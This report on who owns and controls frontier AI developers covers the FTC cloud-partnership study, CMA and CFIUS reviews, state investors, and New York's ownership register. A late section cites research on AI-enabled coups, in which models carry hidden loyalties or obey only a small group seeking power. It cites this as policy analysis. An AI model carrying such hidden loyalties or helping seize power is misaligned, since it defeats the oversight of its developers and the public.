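The FTC can demand information about a deal even if the companies haven't reported it. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer questions about its business, management and relations with other companies, even if it has no particular violation in mind. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It demanded their partnership agreements and documents explaining the strategy behind them. It also asked about oversight rights, decisions on new products, and the subjects of regular meetings between the partners.

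The FTC published the findings a year later in a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff combined or anonymized much of the evidence and blacked out parts of the text to protect trade secrets. Many findings therefore concern "at least one" partnership, which could mean any one, any two or all three of the partnerships studied.

At least one agreement let a cloud company's senior executives advise the developer, and at least one gave a cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The partners used such rights to differing degrees, so the contracts alone would not show how much influence the cloud companies had.

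Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. In at least one case, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause could matter for safety, because it could stop a developer from first trying a risky model on a small group of its own customers.

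The cloud companies held equity in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. Press reports had already described these revenue shares, and the internal documents confirmed that more than one partnership had them. The documents also showed that some of the companies had considered having the cloud company buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive.

The partnerships required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. According to public figures in the report, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company had said publicly that different teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment as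 its first reason for a partnership.

A cloud company that invested this way risked less than the size of its investment suggested. One such company noted that it could use the computing equipment itself or rent it out if its partner ran out of money.

The investors also received information. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI companies would need from data centers in the future. An investor can learn all this without voting rights, and one that also sells competing models can use it.

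The evidence from the companies stops in September 2024, and the staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain after the change of administration. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in the week Anthropic listed that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

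### Britain's decisions

The CMA looked at several of these partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger review. Its reasons differed:

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Why there was no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Too little influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None needed | Anthropic's British business was too small |
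| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence | Influence dated from 2019, and had not become control |

The CMA considered Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic and its computing and distribution agreements with the company. None of the agreements was exclusive, and Anthropic could turn to other suppliers, including Amazon. The CMA concluded that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's policy.

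The CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. It can review a deal only if the target's British sales exceed a threshold, then £70 million, or if the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. The deal met neither condition. The sales threshold is now £100 million, but Anthropic would almost certainly exceed it. At its third-quarter pace of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would need only about 0.2% of its revenue to come from Britain.

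The CMA can't now review Amazon's original investment in Anthropic just because Anthropic has grown. It normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or the important facts become public, whichever is later. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, only a later increase in its level of control would give the CMA another chance to review its stake.

Microsoft escaped review of its OpenAI partnership in much the same way. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Microsoft told the CMA about its next large investment, of $10 billion, in early 2023. The CMA decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements didn't change this. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed, so the CMA could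 act only if Microsoft gained control of OpenAI's policy.

The events of November 2023 raised the possibility that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on the partnership that December and gathered evidence for the next 15 months. Internal documents from both companies showed that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part.

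Supplying OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft more leverage over the company than its formal rights did. Microsoft had been the exclusive supplier for years, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft also held an exclusive license to much of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

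But OpenAI also acted against Microsoft's interests. It brought in other investors, obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks, and pursued deals with third parties. In January 2025, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply computing, which allowed OpenAI to join the Stargate data center project. Six weeks later, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not decide its policy.

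Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI changed while officials were examining it. Microsoft also gained a board observer in December 2023 and gave up the seat in July 2024, amid scrutiny from competition authorities. An investigation can reduce an investor's influence over a company even if it ends without a formal review, though OpenAI's enormous need for computing was another good reason to end the exclusive arrangement.

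OpenAI also changed its account. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither influence nor control it. In September 2024, when it was planning a restructuring that would affect Microsoft's investment, it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs to its business and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The five inputs are redacted from the published decision. A company's description of who controls it can depend on what it needs at the time, which is a reason for officials to read the documents themselves.

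Some redactions hide important facts. The decision states that Microsoft "does however enjoy a right", but the text that follows is redacted. A footnote reports OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft had an incentive to use an unspecified investor protection as leverage over the restructuring. Both passages may refer to the same right, perhaps one to approve certain changes to OpenAI's structure, but readers can't confirm this.

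Critics suspected that politics had influenced the outcome. The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it had appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as the CMA's interim chair. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the result "a bad sign", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry began only the day before the decision, but this is weak evidence of political influence because the CMA had done most of the work by then. The stronger objection is that the law allowed Microsoft's influence to grow for years without a review.

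Other authorities reached similar results. Germany's competition office decided in November 2023 that it could not review the partnership because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it. The European Commission announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

### When foreign investors must file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Investors often file anyway, because CFIUS can investigate an unreported deal years later and the president can order the investor to sell. Two kinds of investment in sensitive businesses require a filing at least 30 days before completion:

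- A foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes, and a foreign government owns at least 49% of that investor.
- The business develops technology that it would need a license to export to the investor, and the investor gains control or certain lesser rights.

An AI developer can count as sensitive because of the data it holds. The rules cover companies with certain kinds of identifiable information, including health and location data, on more than a million people. A popular chatbot could easily collect that much. It's less clear whether AI models trigger the technology rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the most advanced models that developers don't release openly, but in May it announced it would withdraw the controls.

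CFIUS cannot review a small, passive investment, meaning one that gives a foreign investor no control of the company, no access to its secret technical information, no seat or observer on its board, and no part in important decisions about its sensitive technology or data. The investor can also invest through a fund that an American manager controls, provided it gets none of these rights. In that case the manager might not have to tell CFIUS that a foreign government supplied most of the money.

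### State funds from the Gulf and Singapore

Several governments have used sovereign wealth funds and other state investors to buy into the leading American developers. The companies have named these investors, but usually not the size of their stakes:

| State investor | Home | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Mubadala, through a subsidiary | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic |
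| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic |

MGX, a technology investor set up by Abu Dhabi in 2024, has backed three rival developers and helps fund Stargate. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. If MGX received confidential technical information from all three developers, it would know an unusual amount about the American industry. If it is a passive shareholder, it has a large financial interest in AI but little more inside knowledge than other investors.

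Most of these funds would meet the 49% government test easily, but none is likely to come near 25% of the votes. Class A holders at Anthropic have 49.9% of the general vote, so a state fund would need

25 ÷ 49.9 = 50.1%

of all Class A shares. That is about 4.5 billion shares, which would have cost $374 billion at the offer price. The state-ownership rule is therefore almost impossible to trigger at Anthropic, and an investor could hold any number of the non-voting Class N shares without triggering it.

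Mubadala's subsidiary bought about 2.9% of Anthropic from FTX's estate in 2024. According to press reports, those shares carried no votes. If the sale came with no special rights, CFIUS probably had no power to review it. Anthropic itself reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's shares because of national security concerns.

When CFIUS acts, the public may hear about it only through the press. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a small AI chip design startup, and Sam Altman was one of its investors. CFIUS publishes yearly totals by country and industry, but it doesn't name the companies or confirm that it is reviewing a deal.

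Perhaps no American authority knows about all the state money in AI. CFIUS learns of deals that investors report or that its staff find, and passive stakes can lawfully go unreported. The competition agencies receive reports about large purchases of voting shares, but a fund with less than 10% of the votes doesn't have to file if it is buying purely as an investment. Temasek and GIC could each have a substantial holding in Anthropic without any of these agencies having a file on it.

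### American money in Chinese AI

Since January 2, 2025, Americans have also had to report certain investments in Chinese AI companies to the US Treasury, and they may not make others at all. The rules depend partly on how much computation a company uses to train a model. Investors generally must report an investment if training takes more than 10²³ operations, and they may not invest if it takes more than 10²⁵. Lower limits apply to some models trained mainly on biological data, and the rules also cover certain military and surveillance uses.

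DeepSeek's V3 model shows how this works. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in use and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An American buying a stake in DeepSeek soon after V3's release would therefore have had to report the purchase, unless another part of the rules banned it. If training V3 had taken about three times as much computing, the purchase would have been illegal. As Chinese developers train larger models, the rules are likely to ban more investments and require reports on fewer.

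The investor normally has 30 days after completing the deal to report it. The report covers the investment and the company's technology, but the Treasury keeps it confidential. Because publicly traded shares are exempt, Americans can generally buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange without reporting to the Treasury. The reports also omit investments made before 2025 unless the investor later puts in more money.

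The public has learned more from other sources. In February 2024 a US House committee reported that five American venture capital firms had invested at least $1.9 billion in Chinese AI companies. In May 2025 journalists reported that the Treasury was questioning the Californian firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that builds AI agents. Manus used other companies' models, which made it harder to tell whether the rules applied.

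Congress wrote the restrictions into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to issue new rules. The law allows, but doesn't require, the Treasury to publish a partial list of the companies covered. Such a list would help investors avoid illegal deals but would not show which Americans had already invested.

### The case for secrecy

The HSR Act exempts merger filings from public records requests, and a similar exemption covers filings with CFIUS. A company has to hand over its prices, plans and private messages even if nobody has accused it of anything. Most reported deals are harmless, so routine publication would reveal thousands of companies' private information to their competitors to inform the public about a few harmful ones.

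Publication could also damage competition. Only a handful of suppliers can provide computing on the scale Anthropic needs. If each knew the others' exact discounts, it would know the smallest discount that would win the contract. Security concerns make the case for confidentiality even stronger at CFIUS, whose files can contain intelligence about an investor or details of how a developer protects its models.

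Confidentiality may also improve the evidence, because executives who expected their messages to appear in the newspapers would put less in writing. They already have some reason for caution, since Squire Patton Boggs advises companies to remember that merger authorities may one day read the plans they write now.

These reasons don't justify keeping every fact secret forever. The discount on a computing contract matters to competitors while the contract lasts, but an expired consultation right probably doesn't. The CMA's OpenAI decision shows that an authority can hide prices and still explain whether it found influence, when that influence began and what evidence it relied on. American authorities rarely publish a similar explanation when they let a deal through, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found an investor's influence harmless or never examined it.

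Different laws also treat the same facts differently. In January 2025 the FTC had Anthropic's contracts but relied on press reports for the minimum amounts Anthropic had agreed to spend with Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic published the current minimums because investors needed them. Competitors could then read them too, but Anthropic's listing and its sale of shares to suppliers still went ahead.

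## New York's ownership rule for frontier developers

From January 1, 2027, New York will require the largest AI developers to tell a state office who owns them. Lawmakers wrote most other ownership rules with investors, money launderers or mergers in mind, but this one applies only to AI developers. The rule is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, a small part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The rest of the act mostly concerns safety, such as a requirement that large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

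### Who must file

A company must file if it is a "large frontier developer", as defined in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). Such a developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies under the same control.

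DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that computing power to train. A well-funded developer with no sales, like Safe Superintelligence in 2024, wouldn't meet the revenue test. If a large company controlled it, that company's revenue would count too. The law firm Davis Polk says smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports on their models and report safety incidents, but don't have to name their owners. Whether a startup has to disclose its owners can therefore depend on who controls it, and the act doesn't define control.

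Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. It almost certainly covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX.

The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers in New York, will keep the register. Its new AI office opened an online registration portal on November 10, 2026. The office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire only in September.

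### The statement and the fines

Section 1428, as given in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's owners, the names it does business under, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts.

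The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model is transferred or the reported information changes materially. The section doesn't define a material change or set a number of days for reporting one. A Schedule 13D filer, by comparison, has two business days.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day after a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $185 million a day. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document". A disclosure statement probably counts as such a document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that these limits were originally $10 million and $30 million. In November,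 the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The fines are small for companies of this size, but operating a frontier model in New York without a statement is also illegal, so few developers would risk their business in the state to hide a shareholder.

### Who counts as an owner

Under the ownership clause, if a developer or its ultimate parent is "a privately or closely held company", the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more. It must also list anyone who held such an interest in the past five years but no longer does. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only those who own 50% or more and doesn't have to list former owners.

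These groups overlap, since a private subsidiary of a listed company fits both descriptions. The clause doesn't specify which list such a subsidiary should file. The drafters probably meant the 50% list, since they mention listed parents specifically, but the wording could also require both.

| Developer | Status | Threshold | Owners it would probably list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | 5% | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank and any former 5% holders |
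| Anthropic | Listed | 50% | The Founder LLC if votes count, otherwise nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | 50%, perhaps also 5% | Alphabet |
| SpaceX/xAI | Listed, including its AI business | 50%, perhaps also 5% for a subsidiary | SpaceX for a subsidiary, and Elon Musk if votes count |

OpenAI's statement is likely to be the most informative. It would show whether anyone besides Microsoft, the foundation and SoftBank owns at least 5% of the company, which outsiders have had to guess. The clause requires a list of owners but doesn't mention percentages, so the statement might not show whether Microsoft still has 27% or is closer to 23%. If no other holder reaches 5%, the owners of about two-fifths of the company would remain unlisted.

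Amazon could join the list later. At the $852 billion valuation, the full $50 billion it has promised OpenAI would buy

50 ÷ 852 = 5.9%

of the company, while the first payment of $15 billion buys 1.8%. OpenAI would presumably have to renew its statement once Amazon passed 5%.

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027, which would raise its disclosure threshold to 50%. No shareholder has half of its stock, so a new statement might list nobody unless the foundation's power to appoint directors counted as an interest.

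The choice of list could matter a lot for xAI. SpaceX's prospectus contains little about who funded the AI business before the takeover. If SpaceX runs that business through a private subsidiary and the 5% rule applies, the subsidiary would have to list anyone who held 5% of it or its predecessors in the past five years, which could include some of xAI's early backers. It would not have to list them under the 50% rule.

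### Do the founders' votes count?

Anthropic began trading six weeks before the rule takes effect. If it were still private on January 1, it would have to list Amazon and Google, assuming non-voting shares count. It would also have to list FTX, whose bankruptcy estate sold its 7.84% stake in 2024. As a listed company, it has to consider only holders of 50% or more.

The Founder LLC is the only holder Anthropic might have to list. Its single share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. Whether Anthropic must list it depends on what "interest" means. The act defines 16 terms, but it doesn't define "interest" or "beneficially own".

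If "interest" means a claim on profits and sale value, the LLC has none. The act gives this reading some support because it uses "controlling" to define affiliates. Lawmakers could have used the same word in the ownership clause if they had wanted to know who controlled a developer.

But other laws, including the SEC's rule and a New York regulation reproduced by Justia, treat someone who has only voting power over a share as its beneficial owner. The New York regulation covers anyone who "has or shares the power to direct the voting" of a security. A 50% threshold also makes most sense as a test of control, since half of the votes is usually enough to decide who runs a company and half of the profits may not be. On this reading, the LLC exceeds the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. New stock cannot dilute its votes, so Anthropic would have to list the LLC for as long as the LLC's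 special share exists.

The act also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the seven founders in the LLC could count as one owner. Including their own shares, they can cast nearly 60% of the general vote.

The second reading suits a 50% threshold better, but the wording is ambiguous. A careful company would list the LLC either way. Anthropic would lose nothing by listing it, since its prospectus already discloses the LLC's role, and omitting it could expose Anthropic to a fine.

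The Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to fit into the list because it elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no percentage of the profits or the general vote to compare with 50%.

### Where the clause came from

The legislature's original RAISE Act covered safety plans, annual reviews and incident reports, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had proposed replacing its text with that of California's law, but legislators negotiated some additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

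The ownership clause appears in the bill that carried out this agreement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27 with the clause unchanged. California's law has no equivalent, so the clause was one of New York's additions.

None of the bill's ten opening findings about the benefits and risks of AI mentions ownership. The ownership clause sits between the developer's address and its contact details, and the next subdivision covers the fee. This suggests that the clause was mainly meant to help DFS keep track of the companies it would supervise and charge. The clause also refers to "such owner" without first mentioning an owner, so its drafters may have adapted it from a law about registering some other kind of business or property.

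### What DFS still has to decide

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section doesn't clearly require it to name their owners, because the duty covers only a list of developers. Arguably, though, lawmakers had no reason to exclude contact details unless they expected the rest of the statement to be public.

A journalist could still ask for the statements under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and risk assessments from that law, but the exemption doesn't mention ownership statements, which implies the usual rules apply to them. DFS could refuse if disclosure would reveal trade secrets, seriously harm a company's competitive position or invade someone's privacy. Those objections would be weak for Microsoft's well-known stake in OpenAI and stronger for an individual investor whose name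 has never been public.

A developer must list "persons or entities", so its statement could also name a fund without identifying the people behind it. New York has required more from other industries. Justia's *Additional information in annual reports; disclosure of stockholdings* (2019) reproduces a law requiring utilities to name every holder of at least 1% of their voting capital. If "any chain of successive ownership" hides who is behind a holding, the regulator can demand sworn statements from others, according to Justia's *2015 New York Laws* (2015). A 1% rule would probably require OpenAI to name Greg Brockman, whose stake is about 3.5%, and several of its venture investors.

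A developer's filing might also omit a foreign government body that sold a 5% stake before the developer filed. Developers must list current owners whether they are persons or entities, but past owners only if they are "persons", which the act defines to cover companies and other "nongovernmental" organizations. A company owned by that government would therefore probably appear.

The clause doesn't mention convertible notes either. A New York law reproduced by FindLaw counts a right to acquire stock as beneficial ownership, but that definition applies to a different statute. If an investor held 3% of a private developer and notes that would raise its stake to 8%, the developer would have to list the investor only if the notes counted. Vetoes, board seats and exclusive supply contracts are even less likely to count, because they carry no percentage stake.

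DFS can settle many of these questions without a new law. It decides the statement's form and required contents, and it can issue rules to carry out the act. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have proposed a definition of "interest". New York normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so unless DFS uses an emergency procedure, developers will have to file their first statements without a definition. The instructions on the registration form may answer some questions sooner than a rule would.

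### The case for a 50% threshold

The higher threshold for listed companies is defensible because the SEC's 5% rules, summarized in the investor guide *Schedules 13D and 13G*, already make their main voting shareholders public. DFS can look up these names without making companies submit them, and it can use the 50% list to see whether one owner dominates.

This works fairly well for Alphabet and SpaceX, whose founders' power comes mainly from voting shares, but less well for Anthropic. Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, which the federal 5% rules leave out. Anthropic's prospectus lists their holdings as of November 2026, and Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts will probably continue to provide clues, but neither company has to report its exact stake whenever it changes. A New York rule with a 5% threshold for all developers could have required Anthropic to keep both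 companies on a current list of owners.

The 50% rule also applies to any "publicly traded company", including those that don't file with the SEC. If Zhipu or MiniMax grew large enough and offered a frontier model in New York, it would get the higher threshold because it trades in Hong Kong. DFS could still find many of its owners' names, but it would have to look in Hong Kong, which has its own 5% disclosure rule for voting shares.

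### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect a year before New York's law and uses the same tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they don't have to register their owners or file information about who controls them. California may need that information to know whether the full set of duties applies, because an affiliate's revenue counts toward the threshold, as it does in New York.

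National Law Review contrasts California's choice of an emergency agency with New York's choice of a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS). DFS routinely examines who owns the banks and insurers it supervises. That experience may help it write clearer rules on beneficial ownership, though checking an AI developer's investors is a new task for a very small office.

The EU AI Act covers more models than New York's rule because its strictest rules for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level and keep technical records of the model's design, training data and computing use. A developer based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, but none of these duties requires developers to name their shareholders.

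Ownership can still affect how the EU treats a developer. The AI Act gives small and medium-sized companies some relief, and the EU's usual definition of such a company takes account of investors with 25% or more of its capital or votes. A startup with few staff might lose that relief because of a large corporate shareholder. It would have to work out who owns it to know which rules apply, but it would not have to publish what it finds.

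## What AI governance would need beyond existing rules

New York's register will give officials a list of names, but several important uses of that list require facts unrelated to who owns shares.

### Four uses for ownership information

| Task | Facts needed | How fresh | Who must see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding someone answerable for a dangerous model | Who could approve or stop its release, and which companies can pay for the harm | Correct for the day of the release, and kept for years | Courts, regulators and victims |
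| Detecting foreign state influence | Where the money came from, and what information and technology the investor can see | Before the deal closes | Security agencies |
| Spotting leaders' conflicts of interest | Leaders' stakes in suppliers, customers and rivals | Before the company signs a contract | Directors without a stake, and the public if the stake is large |
| Watching for concentrated power | Who can direct or override the developer, and who has similar power at other developers | Within days of a change | The public |

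The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would regulate the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If a subsidiary with $100 million in assets caused that much damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost, plus whatever its insurance covered. The victims would want to know who owned the subsidiary and who had approved the model's release. Their case might take years to reach a court, so a register that overwrites old entries would be of little help.

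Speed matters more for foreign influence, because a foreign government can't unsee technical plans. The size of a stake may not reflect the risk. A state fund that owns 0.5% of a developer and attends technical briefings is more worrying than one that owns 3% and receives only the annual accounts. Security agencies can use information about stakes and access without publishing it, and publication might warn an investor that the agencies are watching.

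The directors who vote on a contract have the greatest need to know about conflicts of interest, and they should learn of them before the vote. The public learned the value of Sam Altman's outside holdings from a lawsuit, long after some of the deals were made. Publishing large stakes would let outsiders check whether the person with the conflict stayed out of the decision.

Disclosure to the government alone would not be enough to guard against concentrated power, because officials could be among those gaining it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group in a company or a government could use advanced AI to seize power. The group could do this without owning any shares, through AI systems that obey only its leaders, models with hidden loyalties, or sole access to the most capable systems.

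### Powers that come without shares

Someone with no economic interest in a company can hold the rights to appoint directors and veto decisions, as Marram's mission trust does. Emergency powers are easier to overlook. A chief executive, for example, may be able to withdraw a model to fix a security flaw before telling the board. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposed SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, starting almost as soon as the act became law. A full account of who can stop a model would therefore include officials as well as owners.

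Dependence on a supplier is harder to measure. Anthropic's cloud commitments are public, but a dollar figure doesn't show how long it would take to switch. Suppose a developer runs on 100,000 chips, rents 80,000 of them from one cloud company, and could find 10,000 replacements a month elsewhere. If that company cut it off, the developer would have a fifth of its computing left and need eight months to recover. If it instead rented half its chips from each of two companies and one cut it off, it would keep half its computing and recover in five months. Recovery could take longer, because software written for one company's chips may need rewriting for another's.

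Lenders gain power when a borrower gets into trouble. A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises such as keeping revenue above a set level. If the borrower breaks one, the lender may be able to demand all its money back or take the assets that secure the loan. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. A lender with similar rights over an AI developer's chips could decide whether the developer kept operating, even though the lender would not appear in a table of shareholders.

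Controlling a model means controlling its weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A board can forbid a release, but it relies on the staff who hold the passwords and encryption keys to comply. The weights are also often stored on a cloud company's computers. Encryption can stop the cloud company's staff from copying the weights, but they could still switch off the computers.

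Security advice can conflict with the aim of spreading power. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, recommends letting fewer people access the weights, because a thief could bribe or deceive anyone with access. But a person with sole access can misuse the model without anyone's help. Requiring two people to act together reduces both risks, though this protects less if one of them can fire the other.

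### What reformers have proposed

Section 12(g) now uses the number of shareholders to determine when a private company must start publishing accounts. Moini would add triggers based on valuation, revenue, number of employees or capital raised. A company above the threshold would publish the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company, but would not have to sell shares to the public. OpenAI would qualify on almost any of these measures.

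An entirely new trigger would probably take an act of Congress, though Moini argues that no new statute is needed. Congress wrote the holder count into section 12(g) itself, but the SEC can define some of the section's terms, such as "held of record".

The reports would also show only part of a company's ownership. The 5% rule covers only voting shares, so an investor like Amazon could stay out of the ownership table.

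*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC treat AI roughly as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. Under those rules, listed companies must report an important cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important, and describe each year how they manage such risks. The proposal would require similar notices for AI incidents, such as a model failure that misprices loans or suddenly losing access to another company's model. Companies would also explain, in a new section of the annual report, who oversees AI and how far they rely on a single cloud supplier.

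To see what companies disclose now, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 of these short-notice reports that mentioned AI, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and few mentioned risks. About two-thirds of the reports they could classify were positive in tone. That figure is rough because they used a small language model to judge tone, but companies used the reports mainly to announce good news.

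The plan would also require more private companies to report to the SEC. When counting a company's shareholders, the SEC would include each investor behind a special purpose vehicle and more of the company's employees. A company would have to start reporting once it had raised a set amount under Regulation D, for example $1 billion over its lifetime, or had 250 shareholders.

A company can sell shares privately without using Regulation D, as Anthropic apparently did in February 2026. Unless that cap covered such sales too, the largest developers could avoid it.

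An SEC approach also limits disclosure to what would matter to a reasonable investor. Investors would care that a developer gets all its computing from one supplier, but they might care less about who can overrule the developer's safety committee until that affects profits. Moini accepts this limit and says securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company as a whole instead of one model at a time, because many risks come from how a company secures its systems and uses unreleased models internally. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Regulators would then have to decide which legal entities count as part of the company. If a parent trains models in one subsidiary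 and sells them through another, regulators would need to know who controls both.

*AI-Enabled Coups* comes closest to addressing who can direct or override a developer. It recommends that developers check their models for hidden loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. It also recommends that governments oversee the leading AI projects more closely. An ownership register would do little to enforce these measures, because it would not show who can give a model its instructions.

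Developers could publish much of this information voluntarily, but outsiders rarely ask them to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, none of which covers ownership, so a developer could score 100 without naming a single shareholder. The closest indicators cover how a developer organizes its staff, who provides its computing, how it prevents theft of its model weights, and whether it has an oversight mechanism. One of the paper's reasons for measuring AI companies is that their incentives shape the technology, which makes the omission odd. A few questions about owners and lenders would fill the gap without any new law.

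### The 2026 bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create a public federal register of large developers and require them to disclose their beneficial owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, adds that the office running the system would decide what disclosure statements must contain and charge fees to cover the cost. New York's section 1428 also combines a statement with a fee, and may have been the model.

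To count as a large developer under the July bill, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, counting its affiliates. The first post's prediction that the bill will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, which it values at $32 billion, may be too hopeful. If the company had no sales or affiliates, it would fail the revenue test and not qualify, however much it spent.

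The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also has a weak definition of an affiliate. The definition covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly, which is the simplest kind of control. The bill's definitions also don't explain what "control" means.

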